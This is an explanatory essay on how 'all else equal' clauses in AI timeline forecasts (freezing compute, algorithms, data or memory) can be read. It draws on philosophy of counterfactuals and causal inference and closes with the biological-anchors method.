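# Thought Experiments and the "All Else Equal" Assumption in AI Timeline Forecasting

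## What these questions ask and which inputs they hold fixed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability for each year rather than a single date. To learn what their forecasts depend on, forecasters ask questions that hold one input to AI progress fixed while the others continue to change. A typical question is when human-level AI would arrive if the world added no more computing power after today.

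Two careful people who agree about most things in AI can give answers to this question that are decades apart, because it leaves many conditions unstated and each person fills them in differently. In the comments under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about a study of image-recognition software, two people spent several paragraphs answering different questions. One estimated that a permanent ban on training runs larger than today's would roughly double timelines at best, since researchers find better methods through many small trials that the ban would not affect. The other objected that once compute stagnates, better methods stop coming too. The first replied that the ban covered only large runs, and that computing would continue to get cheaper.

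Even a literal reading leaves open whether chips already on order count as added, whether worn-out chips get replaced, and whether a company may move chips from serving customers to research. A frozen stock of chips still performs the same number of operations every year, so a developer can double the size of a training run without adding chips by training for two years instead of one.

The phrase *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things equal", is meant to settle which inputs a question holds fixed, but it has two conflicting readings. Whatever the question does not mention could stay as it is now, or as it would otherwise have been. On the first reading algorithms stop improving, while on the second they keep improving at the old pace, which is hard to defend when growing compute made much of that pace possible.

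"Human-level" also needs a definition, and loosely defined targets account for part of the spread in current timelines. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses a prediction of "AGI 2027" that leaves AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) undefined. It compares this with an expert panel's median of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. But definitions don't explain the whole spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

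### Compute, memory, algorithms and data

Compute is the processing that developers use to build and run AI systems. They count it in FLOP (single steps of arithmetic), and the totals are so large that they compare them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Developers use training compute for the run that produces a finished system, experiment compute to test ideas beforehand (mostly in smaller runs), and inference compute to run the finished system for users.

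A question about "compute" can mean training, experiment or inference compute, and the answer depends on which. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) separate them in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their equations, training compute makes a system more capable directly, experiment compute does so only by improving algorithms, and inference compute does not appear. Looser usage causes problems in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which discusses whether capabilities can advance with frozen compute and offers the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a real case. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The DeepSeek figure leaves out any compute used to find the methods that made the final run so efficient, and using less compute than a rival does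 not mean that DeepSeek's compute was frozen.

A chip's memory capacity is how much data it can hold, and its memory bandwidth is how fast it can move that data to the circuits that do the arithmetic. FLOP counts measure neither, so a chip with a high FLOP count can still be slow if it lacks memory capacity or bandwidth. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, holds 80 gigabytes and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second. It runs a language model with 20 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), which take up two bytes each, or 40 gigabytes in total. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read all 40 gigabytes, which takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

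Serving many people at once helps, because each reading of the parameters yields a token for every one of them. But each conversation also needs its own working record. If each record takes one gigabyte, forty conversations fill the chip's memory, and the chip must read 80 gigabytes to produce forty tokens. The reading takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 1.6, so doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would gain almost nothing, while doubling its bandwidth would nearly double its output. A forecaster who holds FLOP fixed but lets memory improve therefore leaves a lot of room for progress, whereas holding memory fixed may leave very little, even if FLOP grows.

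Algorithms are the model's design, the training procedure, and the techniques that make either more efficient. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same compute. Forecasters often combine this progress with physical compute in a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute a task requires, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

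Data is the material a system learns from: text, images, recorded behaviour, and practice tasks with answers that a program can check. Both its amount and its quality matter, and improvements in quality are hard to separate from improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress might come from better data. Some forecasting models do not separate the two. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen his timeline a bit. Anyone who asks what would happen "with today's algorithms" should therefore say whether a team may still clean up its training text.

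All four inputs depend on researchers and money. Researchers design the chips and memory, invent the methods and prepare the data, and money pays for their salaries and everything else. The sums are large enough for money to be a constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, and that a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times more. Holding money fixed is different from holding chips fixed. A fixed budget buys more compute every year as long as chips get cheaper. If chips are fixed but budgets are not, the money goes elsewhere, perhaps into salaries or data.

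### Conditional, counterfactual and impossible suppositions

"What if compute stopped growing?" can be a forecast, a piece of history or a fiction.

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of an outcome on the assumption that some possible event happens. An example is the chance of human-level AI by 2035 if the United States halts construction of new data centres throughout 2028. The forecast can be checked only if the halt happens, and is void otherwise. The forecaster has to account for the circumstances in which a halt would be likely. A country that passed such a law would probably already be alarmed about AI, with other restrictions in force and nervous investors. The probability therefore reflects those circumstances as well as the effect of the halt.

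A counterfactual question supposes that a settled fact had been different. One such question is how much compute a team in 2012 would have needed to build AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of that year, if it had known the methods of later years. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown studied this in 2020 by rebuilding 15 well-known models, and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. A commenter on the post calls these "time-travel comparisons". Researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same machine, but they cannot rerun the intervening years of research with fewer machines, so such a comparison does not settle how a halt in compute would have affected the methods themselves.

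Other questions suppose something that could not happen. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. No factory could supply that much, and nobody will ever score the answers. The advantage of an impossible supposition is that nobody needs to work out how it came about, so forecasters can ignore the causes that complicate a conditional forecast.

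The question about adding no more computing power after today fits two of these forms. As a conditional forecast, it needs a cause, such as a war that shuts the main chip factories. Such a war would also take money and researchers away from AI. The question can also be read as an impossible supposition in which new chips stop appearing and everyone carries on. Both readings are valid, but the war scenario leads to later forecast dates.

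### Freezes, slower growth and jumps

A question must also specify the path the changed input follows. In a level freeze, the input stays at the amount it had reached on some date. In a growth change, it keeps growing but at a different rate. In a one-off jump, it suddenly rises or falls by some factor. The table gives invented figures for the compute available per year on each path, with today's amount set at 1. Ordinary growth is fourfold a year, the growth change cuts that to twofold, and the jump adds an extra factor of ten in year 1, with ordinary growth before and after.

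| Path | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Level freeze | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One-off jump | 1 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 |

By year 5, compute under the freeze and compute under the growth change differ by a factor of 32, though people describe both as "compute slowing down". The jump is equivalent to about twenty months of ordinary growth arriving early, though it looks more dramatic.

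To turn these paths into dates, suppose that human-level AI needs 64 units of effective compute and that better algorithms double the value of every chip each year, however many chips there are. Under ordinary growth, it arrives in year 2, when there are 16 units of compute, each worth four times as much as today. It arrives in year 3 under the growth change and in year 1 under the jump. Under the freeze, all the growth must come from algorithms, and the six doublings needed take until year 6. Suppose a second forecaster accepts all these figures but thinks that, with compute frozen, algorithms would double the value of a chip only every two years. She gets year 12 instead of year 6, and the difference comes entirely from how the two forecasters interpret "all else equal."

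The starting date matters nearly as much. If the freeze begins a year later, at 4 units instead of 1, the first forecaster's date moves from year 6 to year 4. "Today's compute" refers to very different amounts in questions from 2020 and 2026, so answers to the older question do not apply to the newer one.

Growth changes are the most realistic of the three paths, because growth in compute is quite likely to slow but rarely stops abruptly. Epoch AI expects a slowdown, partly because no one will invest the sums needed to avoid one while the returns remain so uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that, to estimate how the slower growth would affect capabilities. Level freezes are cruder but easier to think about, which is probably why they come up so often in conversation.

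### What the questions are for

These questions are useful first of all for finding out which input people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both name 2035, but when asked to hold compute fixed, one moves to 2040 and the other to 2080. The first was counting on ideas and the second on chips, so news about chip factories should move the second forecast more. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* has the same purpose. It says the most important disagreement about timelines is whether more compute alone would be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It aims to make that question definite enough to put a probability on.

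Forecasters also use these questions to test how much a forecast depends on a single assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI 2027 group, does this in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. With his settings, the simulation gives 2029 for an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. He varies the future course of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. By default, each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the one before. A steady rate of doubling, with everything else the same, moves the date to 2034, and a steady rate at the faster pace of recent years moves it to 2030. He then writes, "I'm not sure I should keep my other parameters fixed though", because he had the accelerating trend in mind when he guessed how long a task the AI must manage before it can replace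 the coders. The test is still worth running, but the five-year shift is a result from the simulation, and the real date might move by more or less.

Some governments restrict these inputs or are considering it, so they have a practical reason to ask these questions. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions instead. Such questions need to include the details of the policy. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on building data centres in the United States, and a level freeze would be a natural way to model it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that even a full year of the moratorium might delay the most advanced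 AI by only months, because existing centres would keep running and companies would put the spare money into better research on the chips they have, or into power supplies for when building resumes. That argument depends on a judgement about how companies would behave, which a question that says only "freeze compute for a year" leaves out.

Export controls raise the same difficulty. In late November 2026, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules to prevent Chinese access to computing power. There was also a report that week that advanced Nvidia chips not approved for export to China were already installed in at least two data centres there. A forecaster should therefore expect different answers when asking what China could build with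 no new American chips and what it could build under the American rules.

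## Why "all else equal" is hard to justify for AI progress

The two questions about China differ in what else changes when American chips stop arriving. Economists, philosophers and statisticians faced the same difficulty long before AI forecasting, and most of their work on it applies here. Read carefully, "all else equal" holds fixed only the things that the change wouldn't affect anyway. Forecasters therefore probably can't hold algorithms fixed when compute changes, because researchers use compute to find them.

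### Two readings of ceteris paribus

The phrase "all else equal", or *ceteris paribus*, comes mostly from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) names William Petty as probably the first to print the Latin phrase in an English work, in 1662. Petty reasoned that if new mines let a man bring home two ounces of silver as easily as he once brought one, corn would be as cheap at ten shillings a bushel as it had been at five, "caeteris paribus". Alfred Marshall, who popularized the phrase in the late nineteenth century, compared it to a pound, an enclosure for stray animals, where the economist puts disturbing causes while he studies the rest a few at a time. Marshall thought the causes in the pound were still active, but he ignored them temporarily and meant to combine the partial answers later.

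The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two meanings of the clause. On the comparative reading, other factors stay the same. "More alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, other things equal" compares two drivers who are alike in other respects. On the exclusive reading, disturbing factors are absent. "Planets move in ellipses, other things equal" requires the pull of other bodies to be negligible, not just constant.

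"More compute makes better models, all else equal" can be read as a comparative claim or an exclusive one. The comparative claim is that, of two projects with the same methods and data, the one with more compute will produce the better model. The exclusive claim is that more compute makes models better provided nothing interferes, such as a power shortage or a court order that removes half the training text. Philosophers have long objected that if the speaker lists the possible disturbances, something not on the list will eventually interfere and make the exclusive claim false, while without a list the claim is trivially true because it excludes every case where more compute fails to help. A forecaster who doesn't list the disturbances can excuse any miss by saying that all else was not equal, so a forecast meant to be scored needs a written list.

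On the comparative reading, Schurz requires only that factors independent of X stay the same, meaning factors that X does not causally influence. Factors that X does influence can change. If X is next year's compute, the number of people who finished a mathematics degree last year is independent of it and stays the same. But next year's algorithms depend on compute if researchers find them by running experiments. Taken strictly, then, "suppose compute froze, all else equal" does not hold algorithms fixed. Most people discussing AI instead assume that algorithms stay at today's level or continue on their existing course. Either assumption overrides an effect the freeze itself might have.

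### Which facts survive a false supposition

In 1947, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem using a match that nobody strikes. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, but only given background facts such as the match being dry, the room having oxygen and the wind being light. We can't keep every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman wanted to keep the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, meaning that they can hold alongside it. Logical consistency is too weak a test, since a struck match that fails to light involves no contradiction. Defining the cotenable facts as those that would still have held if someone had struck the match is circular, because it uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents this as a puzzle that every later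 theory has had to deal with.

Suppose the world's compute had stayed at its 2012 level. It is logically possible that researchers at Google would still have published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But much of the transformer's appeal is that it keeps many processors busy at once, and in a world short of processors, people might not have looked for it, or might have tried it and seen nothing special. Anyone who assumes the transformer would still have appeared has already decided how much algorithms depend on compute, which is the question the thought experiment was meant to answer.

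Context partly determines what a counterfactual holds fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine noted that we could say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about his ruthlessness, and the second in one about the weapons he knew. A chip engineer and a machine-learning researcher can similarly disagree about what would happen if compute were frozen. The engineer imagines idle chip factories and assumes research continues unchanged, while the researcher imagines colleagues waiting for time on the cluster.

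David Lewis offered the best-known general answer in 1973. On his account, a counterfactual is true if the outcome holds in the possible worlds closest to the actual one where the supposition is true. At first, closeness meant overall similarity. Kit Fine objected with an example in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war, so judging by overall similarity wrongly makes the claim about the button false.

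Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a possible world similar to ours. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, followed by matching actual events exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding even small violations. Rough resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. Under this ranking, the world where the button fails gains almost nothing from looking like ours afterwards, and it requires an extra small miracle.

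Fine's objection applies to AI almost word for word. If closeness means overall similarity, the closest world with frozen compute is one where the same algorithms still appear on the same dates. Under Lewis's 1979 ranking, the closest such world matches ours until the freeze, departs from it through some small disruption, and then continues in the ordinary way. If researchers ordinarily learn by running experiments, algorithmic progress slows in that world. Lewis's account therefore supports the strict reading of "all else equal" over the conversational one.

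Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity has its own problems. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of a case in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. People say she would have won if she had bet, so they hold fixed how the coin landed, though the ranking gives such later facts hardly any weight. A natural explanation is that her bet has no influence on the coin. Alan Hájek objects more broadly that science makes no use of similarity between worlds. Both objections give some reason to sort facts by cause and effect instead of resemblance.

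### Observing a low input and setting it low

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, worked out how to do that sorting. His theory starts from the difference between observing that a quantity has some value and setting it to that value. *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to the subject, illustrates this with a barometer. The barometer's reading is a good guide to the pressure in a tank, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the pressure.

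Suppose a forecaster finds that few new algorithms come from countries whose developers have little compute. These countries may also have less money and fewer trained researchers, and the lack of money may explain both the shortage of compute and the shortage of new algorithms. The pattern is a sound basis for predicting what the next such country will produce, but a poor one for predicting what would happen to a rich laboratory that lost half its chips overnight and kept its staff.

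Which of the two quantities to use depends on the purpose. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* recommends the observational one for diagnosis and forecasting. Someone who learns in 2029 that the world's compute has stalled should consider everything the stall suggests, including that investors may have lost faith in AI. Someone deciding whether to cap compute needs to know the effect of setting compute at that level. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) treat imagining as a distinct causal reasoning task, alongside seeing and doing. Imagining is needed to ask how algorithms would have developed if compute had stayed at its 2012 level.

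Pearl's method for setting a quantity works on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To set compute low, a forecaster deletes the arrows that lead into compute, so that budgets and chip prices no longer determine it, then fixes its value and recalculates everything downstream. The arrows leading out of compute remain. If one of them leads to algorithms, algorithms change, just as they did under Schurz's definition and Lewis's ranking. To get the conversational meaning, the forecaster has to set two quantities, putting compute at its frozen level and algorithms on their old course. The method allows this, but setting algorithms is a second intervention, and people rarely notice that they are making it. The method also cannot show whether an arrow from compute to algorithms exists, which has to be established from evidence.

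Researchers disagree about whether the effect of setting a quantity depends on how it is set. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because losing weight through diet and losing it through exercise change the risk of death differently. Pearl (2015) answered that his "do" notation, originally written "set", refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that changes the one quantity, and never referred to a choice among such methods. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, takes a similar position, using the example of whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread for breakfast had there been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer seems to depend on why the oatmeal is missing. If nobody had been to the shop, there would have been no bread either, but if the children had finished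 the oatmeal, the bread would still have been there. Virmajoki thinks this is a minor worry, since one can just imagine the oatmeal gone. Asking why it would most likely be missing is a different question, and it has no end, because one can then ask what would most likely have led to those circumstances.

Assuming "all else equal" works well for oatmeal, which can vanish from a kitchen without disturbing much. The assumption is harder to justify for the world's supply of AI chips, because any war or treaty that stopped the supply would also affect research in other ways. Imagining a change in the chip supply alone is still the right way to estimate the effect of compute, but not to judge a treaty.

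### Tests from the study of history

Historians and political scientists have similar trouble with counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for them. A good counterfactual states clearly which cause changes and which outcome to look at. The principles linking that cause to the outcome are consistent with each other and with the supposed change. The counterfactual alters as few well-established facts as possible, and it fits both established theory and established statistical patterns. Its linking principles also have other testable consequences.

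The rule that a counterfactual should change history as little as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule, is meant to exclude suppositions such as Napoleon having missiles. For AI, it favours "suppose one developer had received its chips a year late" over "suppose nobody had made a graphics chip after 2012". The second would also change video games, film-making and much of scientific computing, and a forecaster would have to work out the consequences of those changes before getting to AI. Small changes also resemble real events, since developers do sometimes get their chips late.

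The question about a trillion times more compute does about as badly as possible on this test. Virmajoki, though, does not accept the rule as universal, because if a change in X would have changed Y, then X helps to explain Y, however far-fetched the change. The rule is useful in practice because a far-fetched supposition has no comparable cases to check it against. This seems true of the trillionfold question too. Someone's answer can reveal what they believe about compute, but the record contains hardly any evidence for checking whether that belief is correct.

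A famous example of the consistency test is similar to the AI case. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. One way to support his claim is to suppose that Americans would then have invented the car earlier. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars fifty years early should also predict railways.

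Some people argue that if the supply of chips were frozen, researchers under pressure would find efficient methods sooner. They then have to explain why the same pressure wouldn't also produce more chips. A treaty that bans new chips but allows research would explain it, but a freeze with no stated cause leaves the question open. Virmajoki would accept the supposition even without a cause, and compares it to a culture of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 at the last count, there would be 16,000 an hour later, even though the growth law rules out 8,000 at that moment. This is a fair reply, but the bacteria example is easy because it involves only one quantity and everybody knows the law, whereas forecasters disagree about the law that connects compute to algorithms.

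### The total effect of compute

That disagreement is easier to locate with a little calculus. Write capability as P(C, A), a quantity that depends on compute C and on the state of algorithms A. If algorithms themselves depend on compute, the total effect of a small change in compute is

dP/dC = ∂P/∂C + (∂P/∂A)(dA/dC)

The left side is the total change in capability when compute changes slightly. The direct term, ∂P/∂C, is how much capability changes if algorithms stay the same, as when a developer repeats the same training recipe on more chips. The rest is the indirect term, which is the product of two factors. The first, ∂P/∂A, is how much capability improves when algorithms improve and compute stays the same. The second, dA/dC, is how much algorithms improve because of additional compute, for instance because researchers can test more ideas. Assuming "all else equal" in the conversational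 sense means setting dA/dC to zero, which removes the entire indirect term.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Let capability be effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If P, C and A are the orders of magnitude of capability, compute and algorithmic efficiency, then P = C + A, and ∂P/∂C and ∂P/∂A are both 1. Suppose that tenfold more compute leads researchers to methods that are about three times as efficient, which is half an order of magnitude. Then dA/dC is 0.5 and the total effect is 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so ten times the compute yields about thirty times the effective compute. A forecaster who assumes all else equal counts only the tenfold increase and misses a third of the effect, measured in orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks nearly all ideas come from large experiments might put dA/dC at 2, in which case the assumption would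 miss two thirds.

The factor dA/dC depends on how much time has passed since a freeze. Research takes time, so on the day after the freeze the algorithms are unchanged and the indirect term is zero. The term grows as more experiments go unrun. It covers only progress that depends on compute, so it excludes better methods that researchers would work out on paper with or without new chips.

Even the sign of this effect is debatable. Developers who cannot buy chips may move people to work on efficiency, as predicted in the piece on Senator Sanders's moratorium, and some methods would then arrive sooner. Virmajoki's example from the First World War also involves a response that offsets a direct effect. Each offensive on the western front directly affected the front line, but countermoves left attacking with almost no total effect. A response that strong seems unlikely for algorithms, because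 so much of the field's work consists of running experiments, which need compute. How much algorithms depend on the scale of compute has to be measured.

Data, like algorithms, responds to changes in compute. Developers use existing models to write practice problems, check answers and filter out bad web pages, all of which takes compute. A freeze would therefore affect the supply of good data, so the formula needs another term of the same form, (∂P/∂D)(dD/dC), where D is data.

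Memory limits affect which algorithms people look for. Because chips run short of memory before they run short of arithmetic, engineers have learned to store each parameter in fewer bytes and to redesign models so that they store less data for each conversation. If memory had been plentiful, these methods would have been much less useful, and the same people might have worked on something else. Forecasters who hold memory fixed therefore cannot assume that algorithmic progress would continue in the same direction or at the same speed.

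Money is harder to account for, because it is both a cause and a result of progress. Good results attract investment, which pays for the chips and salaries that lead to more results. After a freeze on chips, the money that would have bought them may go to researchers and data instead, which would reduce the effect of the freeze. Or investors may see slower progress and leave, in which case the field would lose people as well as chips. Assuming "all else equal" hides the choice between these outcomes, although that choice may affect the forecast date as much as the chips do.

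### Inputs that multiply each other

Even if changing one input doesn't change another, its effect may depend on how much of the other there is. Suppose a system has a capability score of 1. More compute alone raises the score to 2, better algorithms alone raise it to 1.5, and both together raise it to 6. If the two effects simply multiplied, the score would be 3, so half of the final score comes from their interaction. Something like this would happen if the new algorithms were designed for large runs and did little in small ones.

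The share of the improvement due to compute depends on whether compute or algorithms are added first. If compute is added first, it contributes a factor of 2 and algorithms then contribute a factor of 3. If algorithms are added first, they contribute a factor of 1.5 and compute then contributes a factor of 4. The table converts these factors into shares of the sixfold gain, using logarithms so that the shares add up to 100 per cent.

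| Order | Compute multiplies the score by | Algorithms multiply it by | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2 | 3 | 39% | 61% |
| Algorithms first | 4 | 1.5 | 77% | 23% |

Compute can be either the minor or the dominant cause of the same gain in the same system, depending on which change is counted first. The range is wider when the gain is measured in points of score instead of factors. Of the 5 points gained, compute gets 1 (20 per cent) if it comes first and 4.5 (90 per cent) if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders is reasonable for some purposes, such as dividing a bonus between two teams, but it doesn't show what a freeze would do. Freezing compute while keeping the new algorithms would lose a factor of 4, whereas adding the compute without the new algorithms would gain a factor of 2.

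According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ceteris paribus laws, Schurz proved that a claim of the form "more X, more Y, other things equal" holds at every level of the other things only if the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defines. In moderately complex systems they usually do interact, and the claim holds only within some range. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms stay fixed therefore also needs to specify their level, because extra compute may help far more with 2015's algorithms than with today's, or the reverse.

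### Inputs that grew together

The size of these effects is hard to estimate from the past because compute, research staff, money and data have all grown over the same years. When inputs rise together, many different explanations fit the record equally well.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that capability has risen by one unit a year while compute grew by one order of magnitude a year and research effort by half an order of magnitude. This record would fit exactly if each order of magnitude of compute were worth one unit and research effort were worth nothing. It would fit equally well if compute were worth nothing and each order of magnitude of effort were worth two units, or if compute were worth half a unit and effort one. If compute were then frozen while research effort kept growing, progress would stop under the first explanation, continue at one unit a year under the second,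 and continue at half a unit a year under the third. More years of data with the same growth rates would not show which explanation is right, because their predictions differ only when compute and effort stop growing in the same proportion.

The inputs have not grown at exactly the same rate, and researchers can use the periods when one grew faster than the others. But these differences are small compared with the shared growth, and errors in measuring the inputs can be just as large as the differences. Time-travel comparisons, such as the one with AlexNet, address only part of the problem because they measure ∂P/∂A, not dA/dC.

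The standard solution is a randomised experiment, in which researchers give a random half of the subjects more of X and compare the two groups. Apart from chance differences, the groups will match in everything that X does not influence, including factors nobody has thought of. No one can do this with the history of an industry, but a large developer could give randomly chosen research teams twice as many chips and compare the number of discoveries they make with that of the other teams.

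Even that experiment would leave doubts. The encyclopedia mentions a trial of a new teaching method that succeeds only because its novelty motivates the teachers, and winning extra chips may similarly motivate a team to work harder. Teams also read each other's results, so a team with few chips can borrow methods that others found with many. The experiment would therefore probably understate how much progress would slow if every team's chip supply stopped growing at once.

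Virmajoki makes the related point that if real cases of X always bring certain effects, then a scenario that changes X but holds those effects fixed has no real cases to learn from. The more effects one holds fixed, the scarcer the evidence becomes. One such scenario freezes compute but has algorithms improving as before. Chip shortages do occur, but researchers respond to them, so algorithmic progress may not continue unchanged.

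### What an artificial clause is still good for

The everyday "all else equal" clause can still be useful. Marshall knew that other causes were active, but set them aside because nobody can study everything at once. *All Else Being Equal* (1999), a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, offers a stronger defence of some of these claims, arguing that they describe stable dispositions or forces that are present whether or not all else is equal. Gravity, for example, pulls on a bridge even when the bridge doesn't fall. Similarly, the direct effect of compute is part of the total effect even while algorithms are responding. This defence is weaker where inputs interact. If the same increase in compute doubles a score with old algorithms but quadruples it with new ones, its effect isn't very stable, though it may be stable enough over a modest range.

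Two people who use a compute freeze to locate their disagreement can each forecast a date twice, first assuming that algorithms improve as they would have without the freeze, and then allowing the freeze to affect algorithmic progress. If their dates match the first time but differ the second, they agree about how chips and algorithms affect capability but disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

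An artificial "all else equal" clause can also set a bound. In the earlier example of frozen chips, human-level AI arrived in year 6 if algorithms kept improving at their old pace and in year 12 if they slowed. If algorithms stopped improving as well, it would never arrive. Year 6 is therefore the earliest possible date, provided that the other figures are right and that scarce compute doesn't lead researchers to find efficient methods faster than before. Anyone who uses the bound should state that second assumption. The bound is enough for some decisions, such as when a government wants to know whether a freeze would keep human-level AI from arriving for five years and doesn't need to settle how much algorithms depend on compute.

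### How to word the clause

A usable "all else equal" clause has to state which input is fixed, at what level, from what date and by what cause, and which other things may change in response. The level matters because inputs interact. The cause matters because a war or treaty that removes chips also has other effects. The list of things that may respond matters most, because it determines whether the answer includes indirect effects. Naming the disturbances that the question excludes also helps, so that nobody can add more later.

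Here is a bad question: "If compute stopped growing, when would we get AGI, all else equal?" It gives no date for the freeze and no reason for it, and it leaves both "compute" and "all else equal" open to several readings. A better version is longer:

> Suppose a treaty among all the countries that make advanced chips takes effect on 1 January 2028, and no country breaks or repeals it. From that day, the total processing speed and total memory of the world's AI chips stay fixed, and owners replace worn-out chips like for like. Developers may use the chips for any purpose. Budgets, hiring, data and algorithms change as they would under such a treaty. By what year is there a 50 per cent chance that some AI system can do any job that people do entirely on a computer, as well as a typical professional and at no greater cost?

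A forecaster can then answer the question a second time, assuming that algorithms and data keep improving at their 2027 pace despite the treaty. If she says 2041 to the original version and 2035 to the altered one, she expects slower progress in algorithms and data to cause six years of the delay. Some of those six years may come from the treaty scaring off investors rather than from experiments that the chip freeze prevented. To find out how many, she would have to answer a third time, assuming that chips are frozen without a treaty or any other cause.

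## Thought experiments that change the amount of compute

In the two best-known thought experiments about AI timelines, forecasters hold knowledge fixed and add compute, rather than removing chips as in the treaty question. The two experiments date from 2020 and 2021, when GPT-3 was the most advanced language model.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that many of the numbers were still changing and that it might contain errors.

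Cotra asked how much compute developers would need to train a transformative model if they had only the knowledge of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used reference points from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is roughly the processing a human brain does while growing up. The highest is all the processing that nervous systems did during evolution. She estimated that our ancestors and their contemporaries together performed about 10^25 FLOP every second (a one followed by 25 zeros). Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, that makes 3 × 10^41 FLOP. She spread 90 per cent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the chance that they were all too low. The median was about 10^35 FLOP, or about 300 billion times the 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

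Cotra then allowed prices, algorithms and spending to change. In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary of her assumptions, the price of compute halves every two and a half years, better algorithms cut costs by about as much again, and developers make a one-time increase in spending of up to 100,000-fold. Over thirty years, the price falls about 4,000-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Algorithms add another 3.6 and spending adds up to 5, for a total of up to 12.2, so the required compute becomes affordable around 2050. Cotra's spreadsheet does this calculation for the whole distribution of required compute instead of only the median, and her median date was a little after 2050.

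Epoch AI describes the method as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which gives forecasters something measurable to use in place of the date. Kokotajlo argued in a review of *Draft report on AI timelines* that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the method by greatly raising the compute requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. The calculation still works, but if data is the bottleneck, more chips won't supply it, and the "compute requirement" is only an indirect way of expressing how long the data will take to gather.

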